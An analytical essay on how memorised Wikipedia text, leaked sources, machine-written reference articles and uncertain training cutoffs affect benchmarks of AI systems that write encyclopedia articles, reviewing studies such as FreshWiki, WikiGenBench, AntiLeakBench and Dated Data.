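A website that republishes Wikipedia as it stood in 2006 has a copy of the article *Lāhainā, Hawai'i*. That version already gives the meaning of the name, "cruel sun", and the 2000 census population, 9,118. It also describes the shops and restaurants of Front Street and the great banyan tree that residents planted in 1873 for the fiftieth anniversary of the missionaries' arrival. Later editing has changed much of the wording but not these facts. GPT-4 could have learned them from Wikipedia, where they appeared 15 years before its training cutoff.

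The same is true of most facts in an encyclopedia article about the town. Whaling ships took on supplies there in the nineteenth century. King Kamehameha III lived there from 1837 to 1845 and proclaimed Hawaii's first constitution there in 1840. Of the major events in the town's history, only the fire and the rebuilding happened after September 2021. A system that has memorized the old page can therefore score well against the reference article even if it has no information about the fire.

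LK-99, by contrast, had no earlier Wikipedia page in GPT-4's training data, and almost nothing about it from elsewhere. It is a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen that South Korean researchers announced in July 2023 as a room-temperature superconductor, a claim that other laboratories soon failed to confirm. GPT-4's general knowledge of superconductors was legitimate background. An editor complained that STORM's article said too little about a computer simulation of LK-99 by the physicist Sinéad Griffin. That was a fault in the research and writing, since the study was from 2023 and GPT-4 couldn't have learned of it in training.

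Testers can measure where a page falls between these extremes, because Wikipedia keeps every saved version of a page with its date. They would take the last version from before the model's cutoff, list its named entities $E_{\text{old}}$, and compare them with those of the reference article:

$$\text{share already present} = \frac{|E_{\text{old}} \cap E_{\text{ref}}|}{|E_{\text{ref}}|}$$

The share of the text that was already in a pre-cutoff version of the page is zero for LK-99, which had no earlier version, and probably high for Lahaina. Shao and colleagues don't report this share for any page. Limiting it would have removed the least fresh articles while keeping their preference for well-edited ones. The limit would address old versions of the page itself, but not facts that appeared in other texts before the cutoff.

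The paper's examples give some idea of how common the problem is. Of the ten topics in its error analysis and sample article, eight are storms, films, matches or other subjects that came to public attention around 2022 or 2023. The other two are older subjects, Lahaina and the Foo Fighters drummer Taylor Hawkins, who died in March 2022. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate mistakes, not at random, so the true share of old subjects could be well above or below 20%.

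As with Lahaina, a recent event brought editors to Hawkins's page, which covers a long career. STORM's article on him describes his tour with the singer Alanis Morissette in the 1990s, his joining Foo Fighters in 1997, a near-fatal overdose in 2001 and albums from 2010 and 2019. GPT-4 could have learned all of this in training. But the article gives his birthplace as "Fort Walton, Texas" instead of Fort Worth. The correct birthplace was almost certainly in GPT-4's training data, so STORM doesn't seem to have used what GPT-4 learned in training for this detail.

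A wider check also suggests that STORM relies mainly on its sources. A second language model, Mistral 7B, classified 84.83% of the sentences in STORM's articles as supported by the passages they cited. One of the researchers examined the unsupported sentences in ten articles and found mainly unjustified inferences and inaccurate paraphrases of the sources, rather than invented content. Memory could still have influenced which documents STORM searched for and which facts it selected from them.

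This influence may differ between systems. STORM drafts its first outline from the title alone, while outline-driven RAG uses search results to write its outline. If GPT-4 has memorized the sections of an old page, STORM's draft can reproduce them, and the final headings then determine which documents STORM uses for each section. Suppose that 20 of the 100 test pages are on old subjects, and that memory adds 10 points to STORM's entity recall on each of them but nothing to outline-driven RAG's. STORM's average would rise by 2 points, more than its lead of 1.53. Running both systems on the same model doesn't rule this out, but there is no evidence that it happened, and STORM's better research is at least as likely an explanation for its lead.

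### Other Wikipedia pages in the search results

A date filter addresses only what the model learned in training, but STORM also searches the web. Shao and colleagues excluded the reference article from the search results, but the exclusion was narrow. In its instructions for running STORM on a single topic, Stanford OVAL tells the user to enter one "Ground truth url" to exclude. Copies of the article at other addresses and related Wikipedia pages can still appear in the results.

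STORM did use such pages. Its article on the 2022 explosion on the Crimean Bridge, which links Russia to Crimea, cites Wikipedia's page on the bridge. The paper lists this citation as an example of inaccurate paraphrasing. STORM gave June 2020 as the bridge's completion date, but according to the cited page, the bridge opened to freight trains that month, and the first scheduled passenger train had crossed in December 2019.

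When something happens to a bridge, a town or a band, Wikipedia's editors often write a separate page on the event and summarize it on the older page. The two texts can share facts, sources and sometimes sentences. A system that finds the summary gets a condensed version of the reference article that already reflects the editors' choice of what to include. It still has to write the article, but it has less research to do.

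STORM's source filter could have prevented this. Shao and colleagues say it follows Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, and Wikipedia doesn't accept its own articles as sources. But Bayer found that the published code only excludes websites that Wikipedia's editors have listed as unreliable or banned, and the Crimean Bridge citation shows that at least one Wikipedia page got through. Shao and colleagues don't report what share of STORM's sources came from Wikipedia, so we can't tell how much these pages raised the scores. It would have been easy to remove every Wikipedia address from the search results.

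STORM also collects tables of contents from related Wikipedia pages before it searches. This is less of a problem, because headings from other articles mostly show how Wikipedia organises a subject. But it gives STORM another advantage in heading recall over direct generation, which relies only on the model's memory of such pages.

### The missing comparison with older articles

Shao and colleagues chose recent pages to prevent leakage but didn't test any older ones, so their results can't show how much leakage this prevented. Direct generation has an entity recall of 5.08% on FreshWiki. It might have scored 6% or 20% on 100 pages of similar length and quality that had hardly changed since 2020. A score of 6% would mean that memorised pages add little to this kind of test and that finding recent articles is hardly worth the effort, whereas 20% would mean that tests on ordinary Wikipedia pages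 are badly misleading.

Borgeaud and colleagues could make such a comparison for RETRO because they tested it on both Wikitext103 and the articles from September 2021. FreshWiki would have needed a second set built to the same rules, since older subjects differ from recent ones in other ways. For example, people have written more about older subjects, so a model may know more about them without having memorised their Wikipedia pages.

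A tester could run a rough version of the test on FreshWiki itself, using only the saved articles and Wikipedia's public page histories, with no new writing by any model. The tester would sort the 100 pages by the share of their entities that were already present before the cutoff, then compare direct generation on pages like Lahaina and pages like LK-99. If entity recall rose steeply with that share, knowledge from before the cutoff would be raising the scores.

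## WikiGenBench and the problem of old facts in new articles

A heavily edited page such as the one on Lahaina can consist mostly of old facts. Selecting only newly created pages doesn't solve this, because an editor can start a page today about a film from 1960. Researchers have tried to select for new content by taking only pages about recent events, having a language model judge whether a page is mainly about recent matters, or asking only about facts that changed after a model's cutoff.

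### Taking only events

*WIKIGENBENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) covers events because an event has a date. It excludes subjects such as celebrities, whose long histories a model is likely to have seen in training, and includes only pages of 1,000 to 3,000 words. Of its 1,320 articles, 309 are for testing and the rest are for training. Each article comes with the sources that Wikipedia's editors cited and the web pages that Google returned for its title.

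The date rule is loose, since the events fall only "primarily" after the cutoffs of the main models tested, which were GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna (a version of Llama 2 with further training). The paper prints one generated article about the League One play-off final, an English football match played on 21 May 2022. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives September 2022 as the cutoff for Llama 2 and Vicuna, so both could have trained on reports of that match. The set also aged quickly. The training data of the GPT-4 version that graded the articles ends in April 2023, and nearly one third of the events happened after that, but the model could have trained on reports of the rest.

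A page on a recent event also contains older facts. The page on the 2023 season of the United States Football League also covers the 2022 season, and a page on a play-off final usually describes the stadium and the rules of the competition. Choosing pages about events probably lowers the share of old facts a great deal but can't eliminate them.

### The floor under ROUGE-L

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write articles with different numbers of documents, each a passage of about 256 words. The row with no documents shows direct generation. GPT-4 assigned the information score, from 0 to 5, without seeing the reference article.

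| Documents supplied | ROUGE-L | Information score | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.22 | 3.70 | 575 |
| 5 | 17.42 | 3.39 | 541 |
| 10 | 17.80 | 3.44 | 560 |
| 20 | 18.44 | 3.55 | 585 |

Without any documents, GPT-3.5 reached 88% of the ROUGE-L score that it got with 20. Common words and stock phrases are a more likely explanation than heavy memorisation. ROUGE-L gives credit for words such as "the", "of" and "in", and any two English articles about football finals share many of them in the same order. Event pages also tend to follow templates, as the All-Ireland finals in RETRO's test did, so a model can guess many of the stock phrases.

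Other results from the same experiments suggest that ROUGE-L depends more on an article's length than on its content. When GPT-3.5 planned an outline and wrote section by section, its articles grew to about 2,000 words and its ROUGE-L rose to 22.27, a larger gain than from using 20 documents. With the same method, the smallest Llama 2 model wrote 4,210 words on average and scored 21.16, although GPT-4 rated those articles only 2.27 for information. With five documents and no outline, that Llama model scored 16.05, slightly less than GPT-3.5 scored without any documents.

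So any fluent article about the right kind of event would probably score most of the 16.22. This leaves very little room for measuring anything else. Only 2.2 points separate a model with no documents from the same model with 20, and a leak that added one point would equal almost half that difference. A low gain from documents is therefore also weak evidence of how much the model already knew.

Zhang and colleagues don't measure the floor directly, but a tester could estimate it with the wrong-page check that would suit FreshWiki's outlines. The tester would score an article on the 2022 final against the page for another year's final, then subtract that score from the article's score against the correct page. The remainder would come from knowledge of the particular match, either memorised or guessed from the title.

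GPT-4's information score is not a substitute, because it was highest for the articles written without documents. Prometheus also scored direct generation highly on FreshWiki.

### GPT-4 on three groups of articles

A more direct approach is to ask a model questions about old and new pages. Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, did this with a version of GPT-4 whose cutoff was September 2021. They downloaded 12,792 random Wikipedia articles and found 818 that editors had created from October 2021 onward. They then had GPT-4 read each of these, and it classified only 256 as mostly about something that happened after the cutoff. By this classification, more than two thirds of the new pages were mainly about older matters. Some were about decades-old films that had only just received an English page.

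GPT-4 then wrote questions about the articles and answered them without seeing the text. In another call, GPT-4 was given the article and graded each answer from 1 to 5.

| Articles behind the questions | Number of articles | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random, of any date | 300 | 3.59 |
| Created after the cutoff | 300 | 2.62 |
| Created after the cutoff and mostly about later events | 256 | 2.48 |
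| The same 256, with the article supplied for answering | 256 | 4.96 |

Selecting by creation date lowered the score by 0.97, and selecting further by content lowered it by only another 0.14. The second step may have had no effect. Assuming individual grades have a standard deviation of about 1.5, groups of this size would differ by roughly 0.14 by chance alone.

This is surprising given how many of the new pages covered old subjects. The groups overlap, which hides a small part of the difference. If 31% of the 300 new pages were also mostly about later events, the remaining 69% would average about 2.7, still far below the 3.59 for random articles. The experiment can't separate two possible reasons for this gap. One is that GPT-4 had trained on the Wikipedia pages for the random articles but not on the new ones. The other is that a subject with no English page until late 2021 is usually obscure,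 so little had been written about it anywhere.

Either way, it gives some support for selecting articles by creation date, at least for questions, but none for selecting them by number of edits, which lets in well-known subjects with old pages, such as Lahaina.

A score of 2.48 is well above the minimum of 1, so on this test, too, a model can earn some credit without knowing the new facts. Kenneweg and colleagues found two kinds of question that GPT-4 could answer this way. Some needed only common sense. For example, one asked what the singer Hayley Kiyoko meant by calling the "color palette" of her second album "darker" than that of her first, which a model can guess without having heard of either album. Others asked about older subjects, such as social media's role in Chinese migration across the southern US border, on pages with mostly recent information.

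Once GPT-4 could search a database that contained the articles, the gap between its scores on old and new articles nearly disappeared. It scored 4.80 on the random articles and 4.71 on those about later events. Memory therefore matters much less when a system can find a good source. But this search was unusually easy, because the database held the page each question came from. A system that has to write an article from news reports and official websites will find less and rely more on its memory.

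### Asking only about facts that changed

Wu and colleagues argue that new text is never a sufficient guarantee, because it may repeat knowledge that a model already has. Their benchmark, AntiLeakBench, starts from individual facts instead. It uses Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Wikidata stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, often with the dates between which they held true. The software builds a question in four steps:

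1. It groups the facts that share a subject and a relation, and sorts them by start date. For Lionel Messi and "member of sports team", the list includes Paris Saint-Germain from August 2021 and Inter Miami from 15 July 2023.
2. It keeps a fact if the object changed after the model's cutoff and the new object differs from the old one. This excludes a player who left a club and then returned to it.
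3. It searches the revision history of the Wikipedia page for a version saved after the change, and checks that the introduction names both the subject and the new object.
4. It fills in a template to get the question, "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?", and supplies the page as the text from which to answer.

The process needs no human labour for updates. Three graduate students checked 200 samples and judged at least 96.7% of the answers and 97.3% of the supporting texts to be correct.

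The researchers then built questions in the same way for periods before and after the cutoffs of 12 models. Most models did worse on facts that changed after their cutoff, even though the text they were given contained the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini's scores, for example, held steady until its October 2023 cutoff and then declined. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination inflates scores on the older facts.

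The multiple-choice results on AntiLeakBench suggest that memory not only stopped helping on newer facts but also led the model to outdated answers. For questions about a single fact, one of the four options was the outdated answer, such as Paris Saint-Germain for Messi. Over the periods tested, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. The rise in outdated choices is more than enough to account for the fall in correct ones. A subject like LK-99 has no old answer to interfere, so the drop on AntiLeakBench probably overstates how much memory would add to a score on a wholly new subject.

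The guarantee is also weaker for questions that chain several facts together, because only the first fact has to be new. Answering "Who is the spouse of the officeholder of President of Finland?" requires the new fact that Alexander Stubb won the 2024 election, but his marriage is an older fact. Another question is about the citizenship of the head coach of American football player Marquez Valdes-Scantling's team. The correct answer is the United States, and a model without information about his change of team would almost certainly give the same answer, since nearly all coaches in that league are American.

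For single facts, though, this is the strictest of the three methods. Nobody selects whole articles this way. Wu and colleagues chose question answering because it lets them control exactly which knowledge a question tests, whereas the knowledge in a longer text is hard to isolate. An article may state several hundred facts, and Wikidata holds only some of them. If testers required every fact to be new, hardly any article would qualify. Messi's page, for example, would fail because its opening line gives his date of birth.

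An article test could borrow the idea by changing what it counts instead of which pages it uses. Let $E_{\text{old}}$ again be the named entities in the last version of the page from before the cutoff. The tester would score only the entities that editors added later:

$$\text{new-entity recall} = \frac{|E_{\text{gen}} \cap (E_{\text{ref}} \setminus E_{\text{old}})|}{|E_{\text{ref}} \setminus E_{\text{old}}|}$$

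Suppose a reference article contains 20 entities, 12 of which were already in the old version. A system that names 10 of those 12 and 2 of the 8 new ones has an ordinary entity recall of 60% but a new-entity recall of 25%. Scoring only the new entities would make pages like Lahaina usable, because the score would depend on the fire and the rebuilding. This method wouldn't work for a new page about an old film, which has no earlier version to subtract. The tester would have to look for the facts in other texts from before the cutoff, which is much more work. Fact-checking tests have the same problem with claims in recent articles that rest on old facts.

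### Reference articles written by language models

Recent pages may also have been written with language models, which some Wikipedia editors have used since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If a model wrote the reference article, a generated article may score well because both texts share features common in model output, such as stock phrases and the choice of what to include. The reference may even contain facts that its author took from a model's memory, which direct generation could reproduce even though the page itself was never in the training data.

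*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) estimates how common such pages are by running two detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. The detectors were GPTZero, a commercial product whose method is secret, and Binoculars, an open program. Binoculars measures how unpredictable a text is to one language model, then divides the result by a baseline computed by comparing two models' predictions. A low ratio suggests machine writing.

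Detectors also flag some human writing, so the researchers calibrated them on 2,965 pages from before March 2022, when few people were using language models to write. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of these pages. At those thresholds, GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles (5.36%) and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.3%). Subtracting the 1% of false alarms from GPTZero's figure gives an estimate of 4.36%. Brooks and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because they could not measure how much machine text the detectors miss.

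Both detectors flagged the same 45 new articles, which is good evidence that the increase is real. If each detector had a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors were independent, they would both wrongly flag about 0.3 articles out of 2,909. They did not agree on any of the older pages. Some of the 45 may still be machine translations of human writing, and editors had marked three of them as translations.

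A test set of newly created pages is more likely to include such articles if the tester doesn't filter for quality. The flagged articles had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general and far fewer links to other pages. Of the 45, eight advertised a business or website, and eight pushed a view on a political subject. Shao and colleagues' quality filter would have removed most of these pages. Their articles also date from no later than September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. But Brooks and colleagues also found well-organised articles that had good citations and would pass a quality filter, apparently by people who knew their subject and used a model to write it up.

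Later measurements give similar figures, though none covers a random sample of new articles from 2026. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) covers articles from the organisation's own programmes, which train students and others to edit. The Pangram detector flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles since 2022, or 5.8%. It flagged none from before ChatGPT, and the share rose from term to term. Those participants had training and supervision, so other new editors may well use language models more. Huang, Xu and colleagues looked at established pages as well as new ones in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025). They tracked words that language models use more often than people do, such as "crucial" and "additionally", in versions of the pages from 2018 to 2025, and subtracted the trend from before ChatGPT. They estimated the influence of language models at about 1% in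 some subject categories, although the estimate depends on the choice of words.

### Whether shared habits change the ranking

No one seems to have measured the effect on article-writing scores. The nearest experiment is on translation. Huang and colleagues took Flores, a benchmark of Wikipedia sentences with human translations, and scored several translation systems against both the human translations and replacements written by GPT-4o-mini. In French, switching to the GPT-4o-mini translations raised the score of Facebook's NLLB model on BLEU, a metric based on shared words, from 87.04 to 96.75. The score of a system from the Helsinki-NLP group rose only from 88.39 to 89.40, which put it well behind NLLB. Neither system is built on GPT-4o-mini, so a machine-written reference can favour one system over another even when a third system wrote it.

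The experiment replaced every reference, whereas a real test set would contain only a few machine-written ones. A rough calculation shows how many it would take. Replacing all of them moved NLLB up by 9.71 points and its rival by 1.01. If the effect grows in proportion to the share $s$ of replaced references, NLLB draws level when

$$87.04 + 9.71s = 88.39 + 1.01s, \qquad s \approx 0.16$$

The original order would stand at the 4–5% that Brooks and colleagues estimate, though the gap would shrink by about 30%. Translating a sentence leaves much less freedom than writing an article, so these numbers don't apply directly to articles. But they suggest that in 2024 machine-written references could distort close comparisons and were unlikely to reverse clear ones.

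### Wikipedia's current rules

Wikipedia's editors have meanwhile tightened their rules on machine-written text. In August 2025, they let administrators quickly delete machine-written articles that met certain criteria, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. A guideline of 24 November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, barred editors from using language models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a broader guideline that also covers existing articles, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

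Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content, and to translate articles from other language editions under separate rules. Editors can also undo a series of someone's past contributions without reviewing each one if that person has a history of using AI, under the guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Since September 2026, the English edition's visual editor has warned users who paste in text that carries hidden data from a major chatbot.

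These rules should reduce machine-written text in future test sets, but they can't remove all of it. The main guideline requires more evidence than writing style before editors impose sanctions, since some people write like language models. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that staff are similarly cautious, treating a Pangram flag as a reason to look more closely and not as proof.

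The exception for translation creates a problem for anyone who selects pages by date. A new English article may be a translation of a German or French one that has existed for years, so a model could have been trained on the same facts in the original. Testers can check for this by using Wikidata to find pages on the same subject in other languages and looking up their creation dates in the page histories.

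Machine-written pages are harder to avoid by date, since every current model has a cutoff well after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A tester can still run a detector on the reference articles, set its threshold on pages from before ChatGPT as Brooks and colleagues did, and compare the systems' ranking with and without the flagged pages.

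## Which versions of Wikipedia a model has read

DeepMind could search RETRO's training data, but most testers have only a model's stated cutoff. For Wikipedia, that date can be too late or too early. If a model's stated cutoff is in 2023, its knowledge of many pages may still best match their 2019 versions. A model may also contain information about events after its stated cutoff.

### Scoring monthly versions of the same pages

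Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found a way to estimate the effective cutoff without seeing the training data. They took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collected each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then tested each model in four steps:

1. Compute the model's perplexity (lower means easier to predict) on the first 512 tokens of every version.
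2. For each month $m$, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest. Call the result $P(m)$.
3. Rescale the averages so that the best month scores 0 and the worst scores 1:

$$R(m) = \frac{P(m) - \min P}{\max P - \min P}$$

4. Take the month with the lowest $R(m)$ as the effective cutoff.

Suppose the opening of a page on a city names its mayor, and the city elected a new one in 2020. A model trained mostly on older copies of the page gives the former mayor's name a higher probability, so versions from before the election have lower perplexity. A single page gives a noisy estimate of the date, but the estimate from 100 pages was close to the one from the full set.

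The same pages gave different dates for models with different training data, so the results can't be due only to the wording becoming easier or harder to predict over the years for reasons unrelated to training. Cheng and colleagues also searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data for near-copies of the pages and matched each one to the monthly version closest in wording. Models generally did best on the months with the most near-copies. However, 512 tokens cover only the opening of a long page, so the method gives little information about later sections.

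van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the test on newer models, including those in the last two rows of the table. The date for OLMo is their reading of Cheng and colleagues' chart.

| Model | Date of the newest Wikipedia dump or training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 (dump) | March 2020 |
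| FalconRW | February 2023 (all data) | About January 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 (dump) | Mid-2019 |
| OLMo | Early 2023 (dump) | Early 2020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 (all data) | May 2019 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 (all data) | September 2018 |

The dates match only for the models in the first row, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes the March 2020 dump three times. For the five newer models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, the effective cutoff was 37 to 63 months before the end of the training data.

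### Old text in new web crawls

Most of the text in newer training sets comes from Common Crawl, which publishes regular snapshots of the web. A snapshot's date shows when the crawler visited the pages, but the text on them may be much older. A website that copied Wikipedia in 2016 and never updated its copy still adds 2016 text to a 2023 snapshot. The site that still carries the 2006 article on Lahaina is an extreme case.

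Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents they identified in RedPajama's training data matched versions from before 2023, even though the data includes the full Wikipedia dump from March 2023. The dump usually supplies one copy of a page, while the web crawls may supply several older ones. As a result, the old wording appears in the training data more often than the new.

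The Pile contains much less web text, and its builders deliberately repeated the Wikipedia dump. Cheng and colleagues also tested Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, without the extra copies of the dump. These models had an earlier effective cutoff because old copies from the web made up more of the Wikipedia text in their training data.

### Copies that deduplication misses

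Developers try to remove repeated text before training, but they can miss copies that differ slightly. FalconRW's developers also removed every page from Wikipedia's own domain so that they could later add a clean dump without duplicating anything. Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia text from other sites in the data. Two documents contain versions of the article "Qing dynasty", and the quoted passages differ only in their footnote numbers, with [147] in one and [148] in the other. When an editor adds a footnote near the top of a page, every later number changes, so a filter that looks for long exact matches no longer finds any.

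Cheng and colleagues don't report how many such copies remain in FalconRW's training data. The public release of that data, RefinedWeb, is a sample of only 600 billion of its 5 trillion tokens. But FalconRW's perplexity was clearly lowest on versions from late 2019 to early 2021, so the data contained enough Wikipedia text to affect the model.

They found similar failures in two other collections:

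- The makers of C4 kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once, but C4 still has two copies of the article on the actress Natalie Portman that differ only in their line breaks.
- RedPajama's web data contains the same text from the article on the actor Adam Sandler ten times, even though its makers had removed duplicate paragraphs.

These are single examples, so they don't show how often deduplication fails. But even a few missed versions could matter, because a near-copy adds almost as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

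### What an early effective cutoff means for a test set

A model with an early effective cutoff may still have been trained on much newer text. OLMo 2 7B fits the Wikipedia of September 2018 best, but its training data includes text from as late as 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues found signs of this newer text in the verb tenses the model predicts. They gave it prompts such as "In 2015 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" or "will". The present and future forms first became more likely than the past forms for 2024, just after the training data ended.

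An early effective cutoff therefore doesn't invalidate a post-cutoff article set. If the newest training text is from December 2023, an article about an event in 2024 is new to the model, whichever version of the older pages its predictions match best.

Old pages with many recent edits are more of a problem because a model may have read several versions of them. Each version of Lahaina's page, for example, mentions the banyan tree and the whaling ships, so a model that has read several versions would find these facts among the easiest to recall. The new-entity recall proposed above for such pages subtracts only the names in the last version from before the cutoff. It should subtract the names in all pre-cutoff versions, because the model may remember names that editors deleted before that last version and restored after the cutoff.

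Effective cutoffs also matter when choosing older articles to compare with the new ones, a comparison that FreshWiki lacks. For the models in the table, pages that have hardly changed since 2018 or 2019 would be a better choice than articles from the last few months before the stated cutoff. Articles from those months would be more similar to the new ones, but the model may have read very few copies of them, and the comparison would then understate the effect of memory.

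FalconRW also shows that blocking Wikipedia's domain doesn't remove its text, because websites called *mirrors* republish Wikipedia articles, unchanged or nearly so, at their own addresses. Mirrors can also copy test articles after a test set is published, which matters for anyone reusing an old set.

### Knowledge from after the stated cutoff

The opposite error is more serious, because the model may have trained on the test articles. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. The date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers then train the model further on examples and human ratings, which they may have collected after the cutoff.

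Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when US President Joe Biden had met China's President Xi Jinping in 2023, and it did not identify a meeting. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They don't count this as proof of later training data, because the press had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. But the example shows that a model can fail to give an answer that it is able to give.

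Such refusals make a model's real cutoff harder to measure. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find the dates when the average score changed. For xAI's Grok-4, the scores fell around the end of 2024, close to its stated cutoff of November 2024. Its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% at the same time, so the test could have missed some later knowledge.

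In other cases, knowledge declined well before the stated cutoff. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an initial training stage. However, in their results, the scores of five models from four developers (Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Moonshot) drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and four companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage at the same time. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text that all four companies collect, seems more likely.

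Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its scores stayed high until September 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a possible reason in a related experiment on the current year. The OLMo 2 models learned to state the year consistently only in the later stages of training. Adding a line to the instructions changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by the models' verb tenses in only 1.7%. A model's statements about dates may therefore not reflect what it has learned from dated text.

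### Measurements on models from 2026

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoided refusals by making the model choose one of four answers. For each month from January 2023 to September 2026, they wrote 200 questions about financial facts that became public that month. They then fitted a line to each model's monthly accuracy that starts at a high level, declines, and then stays at a low level. The measured boundary is the first month at the low level. They repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamplings of the questions to see how much the boundary depended on the choice of questions.

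| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of repeated estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 – April 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March – July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March – June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March – June 2026 |

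Li and colleagues put GPT-6 Astra's boundary two months after its stated cutoff and GPT-5.6 Sol's four months after. These gaps slightly overestimate the models' undisclosed knowledge. A model that knew everything up to 30 April and nothing later would reach the low level in May, so Astra's boundary is only about one month later than expected. For Sol, the expected month is March, which is within the range of repeated estimates. The evidence of knowledge from after the stated cutoff is therefore good for Astra but weak for Sol.

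The questions also cover finance rather than Wikipedia. Thousands of web pages may report an interest-rate decision within a day, whereas a new Wikipedia article may have only a few copies for months. A model could easily know May's financial news without knowing any Wikipedia articles created that month. But it may also know some later facts, because accuracy after the boundary is low only on average and can still be above chance.

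### What developers disclose

OpenAI's documents give several dates for GPT-6 Astra's training data. The model's documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company's crawler collected web pages until about May 2026, and some of the training data is from as late as 6 August. The summary also lists text from Common Crawl, but not which snapshots. The August data may contain no web pages, since OpenAI also trains on user conversations and on material commissioned from professionals. But a tester who picked new Wikipedia articles from May or June couldn't rule out that Astra had trained on them.

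Anthropic's *Models overview* gives each model a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and a "training data cutoff", the end of the broader range of data. In April 2026, it listed these as August 2025 and January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testers need the training data cutoff, but Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* doesn't consistently give it. The page describes Sonnet 4.6 as trained on data up until August 2025, its reliable knowledge cutoff, but uses the same phrase for Haiku 4.5 with July 2025, its training data cutoff. Anyone who relied on the help page to test Sonnet 4.6 could have included five months of articles that the model may have trained on.

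Since 2 August 2025, European Union law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The template calls for the names of crawlers and the period of collection, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

So far the summaries are of limited use for choosing test articles. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers name Common Crawl but not the version. It also criticises vague phrases such as "some data was collected up to" a date. The group found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek also has a summary for V4.1, but Li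 and colleagues found no overall cutoff in it. They found no stated cutoff of any kind for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8.

When the dates are missing or unclear, Paleka and colleagues recommend using the release date, since a model can't have trained on text written after its release. For GPT-6 Astra, that means using articles written after 3 September 2026. They also consider a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, but expect the two methods to give similar dates as developers shorten the time between cutoff and release.

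The release date works only if the model stays the same after release. Anyone can check this for a model with downloadable weights. For other models, Paleka and colleagues believe that nearly all developers leave the weights of a released version unchanged, and Anthropic promises this for versions with a date in their name. OpenAI's documentation lists only one version of GPT-6 Astra, with no date in its name. Li and colleagues recorded their test dates because a developer may update a model without renaming it. Other testers should too, even if such updates are rare.

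### Kaffee and Johnson's proposals

In 2024, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of the AI company Hugging Face and Isaac Johnson of the Wikimedia Foundation called for developers to publish their models' training cutoffs. In *Evaluations Using Wikipedia without Data Contamination*, they argue that testers treat Wikipedia too much as a fixed store of facts. They propose testing models on high-quality content from after the cutoff and on the decisions that Wikipedia's editors make.

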